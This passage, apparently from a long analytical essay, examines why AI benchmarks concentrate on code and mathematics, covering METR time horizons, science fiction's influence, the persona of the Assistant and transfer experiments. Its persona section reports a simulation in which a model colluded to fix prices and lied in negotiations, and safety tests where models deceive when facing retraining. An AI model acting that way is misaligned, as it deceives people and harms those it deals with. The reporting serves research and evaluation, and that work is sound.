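Companies may also want good coding models for their own use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its models, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also describes a possible future, called "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. A company with such a plan would test its models on code even if no customer wanted a programming assistant.

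The plan appears to be working, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Lorica adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

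Outsiders can see only part of this testing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Companies that want to stay ahead in research thus have a reason to keep their most relevant measurements out of their announcements, so strategy may influence testing more than the published tables suggest. But strategy is a poor explanation for some of the tests in those tables, such as GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions.

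### Why safety evaluators test the same skills

Some economic models predict that if AI agents automated AI research, many years of progress at the current rate could take months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that developers have named automating AI research as a key capability to monitor, because it could have enormous effects on society and national security.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than extra computing power or other resources, is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the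 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. To apply thresholds like these, evaluators have to measure how well AI does software and research work.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs to do the task. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein gives three reasons for this choice. These skills are the ones that matter for the dangers METR worries about most, and AI developers have concentrated their efforts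 on them. They are also easier to measure, partly because METR's staff are software engineers and partly because it is hard to write code that recognises good fiction.

Safety alone therefore does not explain METR's choice. An evaluator who tests what developers focus on also adopts their choice of tasks, whatever their original reasons for it. Rein accepts that this can overestimate AI's general ability, but he argues that if the methods that improved models at software are general, developers should be able to apply them fairly easily to other work once they turn to commercial uses. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues instead that progress on METR's chart is unlikely to generalise because the chart measures "exactly what the labs are focusing on". A developer could score higher on it by training on more machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, especially as METR then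 had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths. METR has since added tasks, though it calls results above 16 hours unreliable.

METR recognizes that software tasks do not represent work in general. It says that a two-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that most jobs involve dealing with people and with results that no algorithm can score.

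### Testing the explanations on particular tasks

Irpan, Wei and Rein each explain a choice of tasks, but none of them tests the explanations against one another, so any comparison has to be inferred from their accounts. Contest mathematics is both familiar to builders and easy to mark, so it can't show which of these led them to choose it, though some other tasks are more informative.

| Task | Familiar to engineers, or admired by them? | Can a program mark it? | What happened |
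|---|---|---|---|
| Writing without commas | No | Yes | IF-Eval was among the 15 favourite tests of 2025 |
| Bookkeeping and tax forms | No | Largely, with prepared answers | Present in agent benchmarks, absent from the 15 favourites |
| Written proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | No, human judges marked them | Google entered and announced a gold-medal score |
| Chess puzzles | Yes | Yes | Apparently little effort from AI companies |

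Benchmark makers have covered bookkeeping and tax to some extent. The agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied include checking expense categories and filling in tax-credit forms. That is more coverage than we would expect if builders chose only familiar tasks, but less than we would expect if they chose only by ease of marking. Heiner describes AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that is marked by a program. By his account, the Claude model Fable got one task right 80% of the time but scored only 20% on it, because the checker was too strict and accepted only one phone number format.

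Yet none of the 15 tests that companies favoured in 2025 assessed a professional task outside software. Ease of marking thus roughly predicts which tasks benchmark writers chose, while familiarity better predicts which tests companies chose to advertise. Money could also explain the companies' choice if they expected mostly programmers to read their announcements.

The use of the Mathematical Olympiad to test AI supports the idea that status influences which tasks builders choose. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, says in a podcast that two judges score each solution using detailed rubrics and then argue over the result. Google accepted this slow procedure for a contest that people in AI admire. But the contest already had judges, so Google did not need to find any.

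Familiarity and ease of marking don't explain why AI companies seem to neglect chess puzzles. Models have made only halting progress on Epoch AI's benchmark of these puzzles, and Burnham presumes that AI companies care less about improving on it. Commercial and strategic motives would explain the neglect, since few customers pay for chess and it doesn't speed up AI research. Chess may also have lost its prestige as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

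The newer tests of professional work support the view that marking was a real obstacle. Burnham says benchmarks have rarely covered anything outside mathematics, science and coding. None of the three exceptions he discusses is marked by a simple program. APEX-Agents, which covers corporate law, management consulting and investment banking, uses a language model to apply detailed rubrics, while people grade GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Coverage widened when test builders accepted more expensive or less certain marking. But the difficulty of marking can't explain why companies showed so little interest in bookkeeping, which never needed such methods.

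### How quickly the tests followed the users

If familiarity affects which tasks builders choose, their tests should change slowly when their users change. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and people with no interest in programming soon used it to write and revise text. Nearly three years later, the companies' favourite tests still did not measure the quality of prose. By September 2026, OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra put computer use and professional work ahead of coding. The tests moved in the right direction, but late and only part of the way, as we would expect from anchoring.

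Models' limited abilities also explain part of the delay. METR's researcher says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. A test of complete freelance projects would have been of little use in 2023, because every model would have failed. Even the models Epoch AI discusses in its podcast failed badly on the Remote Labor Index, and one that was asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. But models could already revise emails and summarise articles in 2023, so their limited abilities do not explain why tests neglected those uses.

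### Where a deliberate choice ends and anchoring begins

Builders who choose tests for money, strategy or safety, or because the tests are easy to mark, are choosing deliberately and need not be anchored. Even a preference for familiar tasks is not necessarily an error. Wei says openly that he favours tests of intelligence and that people from other backgrounds prefer other tests.

His statement that exam problems and mathematics are central to intelligence is a better candidate for anchoring, because it is a belief about what the tests measure, and that belief could be wrong. MMLU-Pro gives mathematics and physics more weight, which reflects a similar belief. OpenAI's surprise at the film-makers' request also looks like a sincere oversight. These few cases do not show how common such errors are among builders.

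Familiarity can also influence which tasks seem easy to check. Engineers write tests for code every day, but they are less likely to know how other professions check their work. Burnham gives the example of an insurance company, where a senior claims adjuster signs off a junior colleague's report. Somebody who has never worked in insurance could sincerely conclude that nobody can mark such a report reliably, although marking it is part of the senior adjuster's job. A builder who left insurance out for this reason would call the decision practical, but it would rest on a mistake about how insurers work.

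## Has science fiction shaped what AI is expected to do?

In some versions of the anchoring claim, builders anchor on the talking computers and robots of science fiction as well as on their own work. This could mean that novels and films influence AI researchers, that they gave people the wrong idea of what a language model is, or that this wrong idea then affected the tests. Small studies give reasonable evidence that fiction influences researchers, but there is very little evidence that it has affected tests of ability.

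People in AI sometimes describe the field in terms of fiction. In a 2017 book, the computer scientist Hector Levesque described AI as an attempt to get machines to act "the way they do in the movies". McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, wondered whether this was a joke but thought Levesque seemed quite serious. McCarty had trouble finding thorough studies of how AI and science fiction are related, and was asking other scholars for them.

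### What AI researchers read

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure, and combined the interviews with earlier evidence to identify six roles that literature plays in the field. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each role.

| Role of literature | Example |
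|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a "cooler interface" |
| Career choice | Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics |
| Forming a community | A major research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Communicating science | Researchers bring up *The Terminator* in public, sometimes to explain how little it resembles their work |
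| Ethical thinking | One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another named *Madame Bovary* |
| Imagining future societies | Banks's Culture novels, and the Bloomsbury group as a model for life without work |

Science fiction's influence on research focus matters most for the anchoring claim, but the examples of it are weak. The network team already had its research ideas when *Neuromancer* came out. Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing (which deals with human emotions), said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave, but that is an influence of literature rather than of fictional machines.

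Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, did take an idea directly from Clarke's fiction, but it had nothing to do with AI. He spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying to design a space elevator, and failed.

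Twenty interviews can show that science fiction plays a role for some researchers, but not how common that is. If the 20 were a random sample and ten had mentioned some influence, the true share among all researchers could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. People who agree to talk about their reading may read more than their colleagues. The study covered British researchers, while most of the companies whose tests Baack and colleagues counted are American or Chinese. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call it a pilot study, and Dillon says others need to test the six categories.

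A larger survey would also need a comparison with other professions. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, carried out two surveys of astronomers in Britain because the evidence for the well-known link between their field and science fiction was mostly anecdotal. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* used 14 interviews at a NASA centre to look for similar influences. If astronomers and rocket engineers read as much science fiction as AI researchers do, the habit may be common among people who like science, and it would then be a poor explanation for anything peculiar to AI.

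### Fictional machines as product goals

Technology executives have been more open about fiction's influence on them. According to Big Think, Jeff Bezos of Amazon cites Banks's Culture series, in which powerful AIs called Minds often run things, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has named Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. Some builders have gone further and named a particular fictional machine as their goal. Amit Singhal, then head of Google's search engine, said in 2013 that the company wanted to build the computer from *Star Trek*, which answers the crew's spoken questions. Amazon executives have named the same computer as the inspiration for the Echo, the speaker that runs its assistant Alexa. In May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive Sam Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls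 in love with his operating system.

These statements are partly marketing, since mentioning a famous film is a quick way to explain a new product. They also don't prove that the wish came from the story. In 1950, sixteen years before *Star Trek* was first broadcast, Turing proposed a machine that could converse on almost any subject.

Even if the builders were sincere, these stories would not have led them to the tests they chose. The *Star Trek* computer mostly looks things up, and the nearest equivalent among the 15 favourite tests of 2025 is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The operating system in *Her* sorts its owner's email and proofreads his letters. Reviewing prose is an everyday use for which Miller and Tang found no widely used test. Neither machine solves contest mathematics problems, which the builders did choose as tests. Tests based on these two stories would have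 been closer to what ordinary users ask for.

The computer HAL 9000 plays chess in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. AI researchers' favourite test probably influenced the fiction here, since Minsky advised the film's makers, and by then researchers had been working on computer chess for well over a decade.

Fiction also leaves out some kinds of work. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction rewards "maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". Charles Stross, another novelist, said in the same article that writers more often intend their futures as warnings than as goals. An AI that reconciles a firm's accounts correctly every month is useful but would make a dull character, so a builder who got all their ideas from novels would probably neglect office work too.

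### HAL or the Library of Babel

A story can limit what people imagine without convincing them that it will come true. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one. The students described the bad futures easily and vividly, often using *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, although 45 of the 60 did not like science fiction. About a third sometimes only named a film and expected the interviewer to know the rest. The students' good futures were vague, such as better healthcare or more security. The students did not usually treat the films as forecasts, though they thought milder versions of the problems might be real. The study did not cover people who build AI, but many of them grew up with the same films.

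Ted Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English, thinks fiction has similarly limited how people understand language models. His *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning* (2021) responds to critics who said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned only correlations between words and so was not an important step towards AGI. Underwood largely accepts their description of the model. When GPT-3 writes a sentence, he says, it is estimating how probable that sentence is among all those its training data make possible, rather than expressing an opinion. This range of possibilities, which he calls a latent space, is vast and includes what Jerome K. Jerome, a Victorian humorist, might have written about Twitter.

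Underwood compares a language model with a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach bananas. The chimpanzee has a goal and a plan, and a language model by itself has neither, so the chimpanzee is ahead by that standard. He finds the standard "bizarrely parochial". He argues that people are already very good at wanting things and making plans, and don't especially need a machine to do it for them. They are much worse at imagining every shape a protein could fold into. A model can help them explore such possibilities, and he thinks it can do the same in storytelling. He adds that culture coordinates what people do without being intelligent itself, which is close to the later idea of AI as a cultural technology.

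Underwood therefore prefers a different story, "The Library of Babel" by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a library holds every possible book of a fixed length. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line and 25 symbols to choose from. The number of possible books has about 1.8 million digits, and nearly all of the books are gibberish. A language model differs from the library because it gives much higher probabilities to text that resembles what people have written. Underwood accounts for this difference by describing machine learning as a thread that leads readers through the library.

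On this view, a tester who asks only whether a model can finish a task is judging it as a failed agent and will miss much of its value. But Underwood's own example suggests that fiction is only partly to blame. He says primates understandably think of a model of the world as something an individual makes to reach bananas, so people might have made the same mistake even without stories about robots.

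### Then the models became agents

Underwood predicted that the exciting and frightening things about the next decade would be "not even loosely analogous to robots". He allowed that autonomous AI might become a reality "a few decades from now", but it took less than five years. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe coding assistants that search a company's programs for the information they need to finish a job. They also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a business with instructions to maximise profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. These systems resemble HAL much more than a library, so Underwood's claim was wrong as a forecast.

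Underwood's claim about what people need from a model has held up better. In Google's records, people using Gemini for non-routine mental work rarely handed over the whole task and more often wanted drafts, comments or ideas. This is close to the collaboration he had in mind, though Claude Code is a large exception.

Underwood had written that a language model does not pursue goals "by itself", and builders did have to add tools and programs that keep prompting the model until a job is finished. They also trained models on tasks where a checker rewards success. Builders thus chose to make agents, and someone who believes in the influence of fiction could say they did so because they had always imagined AI that way.

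Commercial incentives explain the same choice at least as well, since customers pay for finished work. Goal-directed programs also have a history within the field, where Newell, Shaw and Simon modelled the General Problem Solver's pursuit of goals on their volunteers rather than on fictional robots. Agents first became useful in areas such as software, although few famous fictional robots repair code. This fits commercial and practical motives better than literary ones, since software customers were eager and programs could check the results.

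### The assistant as an invented character

Fiction enters AI systems more directly through the text developers train them on. A newly trained language model will continue any document it is given. Developers can turn it into an assistant by giving it a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and having it write the Assistant's next lines. Marks and colleagues describe an early example from 2021, in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before each new request. Developers now train the model further to adjust how the Assistant replies.

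The Assistant is therefore a character that somebody had to invent, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers did this without thinking hard enough about who the character was. Yazan (2026) writes in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* that the Assistant has a job description but no biography. In a discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist says that people either chose most of the Assistant's noticeable traits early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or left the model to fill them in. Even having the Assistant think of itself as an AI was a choice. On this account, a developer is always "making some guy with some set of traits", even when they believe they are only making a useful tool.

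A model can fill in the missing traits from science fiction, among other sources. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 that implied it had a secret goal, and the model completed the reply by giving the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example in accounts of AI taking over the world, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it. The result shows that the model had learned the story and could apply it to the Assistant. It doesn't show that the model had been hiding a plan, because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal themselves.

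Experiments that change the training data are better evidence. Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the early training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. According to IFLScience, Anthropic found that training on stories about well-behaved AI, mixed with documents about how Claude should act, significantly reduced misaligned behaviour in its tests. Because Anthropic combined the two, the result does not show how much the stories contributed. Anthropic's short account, *The persona selection model*, mentions HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" that comes with being an AI, and proposes better role models.

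Users' expectations can matter as well. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange with it, which then led the chatbot to behave as they had expected. A benchmark that sends every model the same neutral questions would not detect this effect.

Some people doubt that the stories matter much once developers have finished training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to nostalgebraist that later training far outweighs the effect of earlier discussion of dangerous AI. Yazan's results fit this fairly well. He had four models choose repeatedly between pairs of qualities that a future update might improve. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average, while independence from other people's judgements ranked in the bottom third. A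 model imitating HAL would presumably have chosen differently. But these were only stated preferences, and two of the four models reversed nearly half of their clear choices when the order of the options was swapped.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that this is not peculiar to AI, because people also start out with vague identities and fill them in as they go. Even if he is right, most benchmarks measure the performance of the Assistant, one of many characters a model could play. So if the Assistant's short stories are bland, that may reflect a decision about its personality more than a limit on what the model could write.

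### AGI in the benchmark papers

Fiction could have anchored the tests only if expectations taken from stories influenced the people who write benchmarks. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind five popular tests of general knowledge and found appeals to AGI in most of them, which is the nearest thing to evidence of this influence.

The papers on MMMU and MMLU-Pro both adopt "Levels of AGI", a framework by Morris and colleagues that ranks AI systems on five levels by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. The third level, "Expert AGI", requires a system to match at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The MMMU paper says that monitoring progress towards this level is important both intellectually and for society, because reaching it could let employers replace people with machines.

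Baack and colleagues object that the framework does not settle how to measure such progress. It does not define who counts as a skilled adult, which matters a great deal because someone at the 90th percentile of all bilingual adults might be a below-average professional translator. Morris and colleagues do suggest that a test of AGI should cover learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people are thinking. Exam questions with fixed answers test none of these directly, so MMMU and MMLU-Pro fall short even by the standard their papers cite.

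The case is less clear for the other two tests in which Baack and colleagues find the influence of AGI. GPQA Diamond was meant to have questions that non-experts could not answer even with a search engine, so that researchers could study how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors. Baack and colleagues see an AGI narrative in this, and add that a high score can make a model look dangerously superhuman. The scenario appears in plenty of novels, but it is also a practical problem for any manager who has to approve an AI's work in a field they don't know. A company might also report its GPQA score simply because a hard science exam sounds impressive.

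Humanity's Last Exam has the most theatrical name of the five, and its makers originally planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand". Baack and colleagues argue that such branding makes AGI seem inevitable. But the Humanity's Last Exam paper makes more modest claims about what a high score would show, and it justifies the emphasis on mathematics with a belief about reasoning, not a vision of the future.

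The subjects of the five tests give the argument some support. The four tests in which Baack and colleagues report an appeal to AGI lean further towards the builders' own subjects than MMLU, where they report none. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics account for a third of the questions in MMLU, about half in MMMU and MMLU-Pro, at least 70% in Humanity's Last Exam and 100% in GPQA Diamond. But five tests are very few, and MMLU is the oldest of them. Its successors' designers also wanted harder questions, which would probably have favoured mathematics and physics whether or not anyone had mentioned AGI.

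The idea of AGI also has roots outside fiction. The founders of the field were trying to build general problem solvers in the 1950s, and the definition of Expert AGI reads like something a labour economist might write. A person who had never seen a science fiction film could still want to know when software will be able to do most office jobs. Anyone who took that question seriously would test management, law and bookkeeping. The problem with the benchmark papers is that they borrow a very broad goal and then measure progress towards it with exams.

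Neither surveys of researchers' reading nor analyses of benchmark papers show whether science fiction has influenced AI tests. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard asked researchers about books, not about how they design evaluations. Baack and colleagues analysed the text of benchmark papers, where we can find an ambition but not its source. Interviews with the people who wrote MMMU or GPQA would be more informative, especially if they covered the tasks those people considered and rejected.

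Some safety tests do use fiction directly. Researchers invent a situation, such as a company planning to retrain a model against its values, and watch whether the model deceives anyone. In *the void*, nostalgebraist criticises such experiments, and in the later discussion points out that models have trouble telling whether a situation is real. Sam Marks, in a reply, understood the worry to be that people are setting up a story in which the AI turns against humanity. Another commenter defended the experiments, arguing that showing a behaviour is possible is often enough to justify further research. However, researchers use these tests to look for dangerous behaviour, which has little to do with why a company reports a mathematics score instead of a bookkeeping one.

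## Does skill at code and mathematics predict skill at other tasks?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but those results cover only the tasks that people have tested. They give some support to the strongest defence of narrow testing, which is that one general ability determines how well a model does at everything. If that were true, the model that wrote the best programs would also write the best letters and give the best legal advice, and a few cheap tests of code and mathematics would be enough to find it.

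### Correlation and the common factor

Researchers calculate a correlation to measure how closely scores on two tests are related across a group of models. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test, and 30, 40, 70 and 60 on a coding test. Both averages are 50. For each model, we multiply its distance from the average in mathematics by its distance from the average in coding, then add the products: (−30 × −20) + (−10 × −10) + (10 × 20) + (30 × 10) = 1,200. The squared distances add up to 2,000 in mathematics and 1,000 in coding. Dividing 1,200 by the square root of 2,000 × 1,000, which is about 1,414, gives a correlation of 0.85. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

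With three or more tests, we can ask whether a single hidden ability, or common factor, could produce all the correlations. Psychologists have analysed human intelligence tests this way for over a century. The simplest method assumes that the tests have nothing else in common. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden ability, and the correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings.

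For example, suppose mathematics and coding correlate at 0.72, mathematics and letter-writing at 0.45, and coding and letter-writing at 0.40. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.5 for letter-writing reproduce all three correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the differences between models that the hidden ability accounts for, which is 81% in mathematics, 64% in coding and 25% in letter-writing. The average is 57%. If we replaced the letter-writing test with a physics exam that had a loading of 0.85, the average would rise to 72%, although the models would be the same. A suite of similar tests therefore makes the hidden ability look more general than it is. We also could not have worked out the loading for letter-writing from the mathematics and coding scores alone.

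The correlation also depends on which models are compared. In a set of models from both 2023 and 2026, scores on almost any two tests will be highly correlated, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 for a similar reason, but a teacher can't find the best reader in a class by picking the tallest child. Buyers usually choose among this year's models, so a correlation that comes from mixing old and new models doesn't help them choose.

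### One number from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score we should expect from a model on a benchmark:

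expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

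Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope at the same time. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link tests 1 and 3. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same approach to forecast future capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

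Epoch AI assumes a general ability by giving each model only one C in the formula, so the index does not test whether there is one. Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so if a benchmark depended heavily on some other skill, its scores would fit the formula badly and it would look noisy. Epoch AI has described benchmark scores as general capability plus "Claudiness", a second pattern named after Anthropic's models.

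The index is also calculated only from benchmark scores. The forum post *General capability* describes what it measures as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks", and calls this a funhouse mirror of capability in general. It adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. This is a serious problem if builders train for the same 41 tests, because the index would then rise faster than ability at everything else.

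In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were at the top of the index. Those two may still have been the best of the six, so the result doesn't show that the index ranks models wrongly. But an employer needs to know whether a model's work is good enough to use, and can't tell that from a high place on the index.

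Strong results on parts of a job may not predict success at the whole job. In Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), which reports on agents doing scientific research, GPT-5.5 led several categories and came within 5.1 points of Claude Opus 4.7 overall, at less than half the cost per problem. It was strong in coding, understanding the literature and analysing data, but did worse at end-to-end discovery. This might be because research needs some further ability, or only because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

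### What happens when a model trains only on mathematics

Correlations can't show whether improving a model's mathematics improves anything else. To find out, researchers have to train a model on mathematics and then test it on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Many had gained little or nothing in other fields. Training method seemed to matter more than size or design, but the models differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

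The researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on one set of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, either with or without its long reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model tried the problems itself, and the researchers rewarded correct answers. They then gave every version 12 tests in three groups. The mathematics group had four tests, including two years of the AIME contest. The "other reasoning" tests covered graduate-level science, programming, planning and medical questions. The "non-reasoning" tests covered conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and detecting made-up information.

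| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These are average percentages for the four tests in each group. Imitating long solutions greatly improved the model's mathematics score but cut its non-reasoning score by more than half. Reinforcement learning improved all three averages, an encouraging sign that training on mathematics may help with other tasks.

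The individual scores are less encouraging. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%. The low starting score may mean the untrained model had trouble formatting its answers. Reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points on the medical questions, compared with 26 in mathematics.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test, they divide the gain by the original score, so a rise from 10 to 15 counts as 50%. They average these relative gains within each group of tests, then divide the average for the other tasks by the average for mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning version, the average relative gain on non-reasoning tasks was 29% of the gain in mathematics. But almost nine-tenths of that figure comes from the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without this test,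 the index would be about 5%. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

Huan and colleagues think imitation did so much harm because it changed the model more than necessary. After reinforcement learning, the model's next-word probabilities stayed closer to the original ones, and the largest changes in mathematics affected logical words such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problems. Their measure of changes inside the model fits this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the average shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitating long solutions (38.2), although the first version scored 53.2 on those tasks and the second only 21.1.

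The experiment used one fairly small model, and companies train their products on many subjects at once. But the experiment showed that a model that improves at mathematics can get better, stay the same or get much worse at other tasks, depending on the training method. A high mathematics score therefore can't replace tests of other tasks unless the reader knows how the company trained the model. The experiment also didn't test letter writing, management or legal advice. All 12 tests, including the ones labelled "non-reasoning", have answers that the researchers could score for accuracy.

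### Rising together, far apart

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time people take to do the task, so horizons can be compared across fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) starts from software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. On these tasks, the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons.

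An early version of the comparison put the software horizon at about an hour and a half, with roughly similar horizons for contest mathematics, science questions, understanding videos and Tesla's self-driving. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, the horizon was around a minute, about 100 times shorter than for software. Companies now advertise their models' skill at using computers, so the gap may well have narrowed since then.

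Scores in two fields can be highly correlated even when one field is years behind. If the horizons in both fields double every seven months, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's will take almost four years to reach software's current level. Meanwhile, better models will be better at both, and the correlation will be close to 1. Someone who looked only at the correlation might conclude that an agent good at software could also be trusted to fill in web forms. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so some could be a thousand times longer than others.

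METR also says that its horizon is closer to what a new hire or remote contractor could do than to what an experienced employee could. An eight-hour task in the tests comes with the information it requires, whereas an employee's eight-hour task may depend on years of knowing the firm and its customers. The same model could therefore have a long horizon on software tests and a much shorter one in a software job.

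### Diagnosis, a success outside engineering

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the complex cases.

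The test was more realistic than a medical exam. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a paper on an earlier version, Nori, Daswani and colleagues object that most medical tests of language models use multiple-choice questions or descriptions that give all the facts at once. A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and revise the diagnosis as the results come in. MAI-DxO does this with a simulated panel of clinical experts who work together on the case, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The benchmark also estimates the cost of the tests the system orders.

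The 2025 version scored 85.5% on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Critics thought the comparison was unfair. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, pointed out that the physicians had not been allowed to use textbooks or consult colleagues, and that 21 were too few for broad conclusions. The 2026 study did not establish whether patients would do better, and Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

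This result counts against the idea that models are good only at engineers' subjects. It is weaker evidence that skill at code and mathematics transfers to medicine by itself, because Microsoft built a system specifically for diagnosis around its language models. Diagnosis is also very different from programming, but the cases, like programming tests, had known right answers.

### Judging research, a failure inside it

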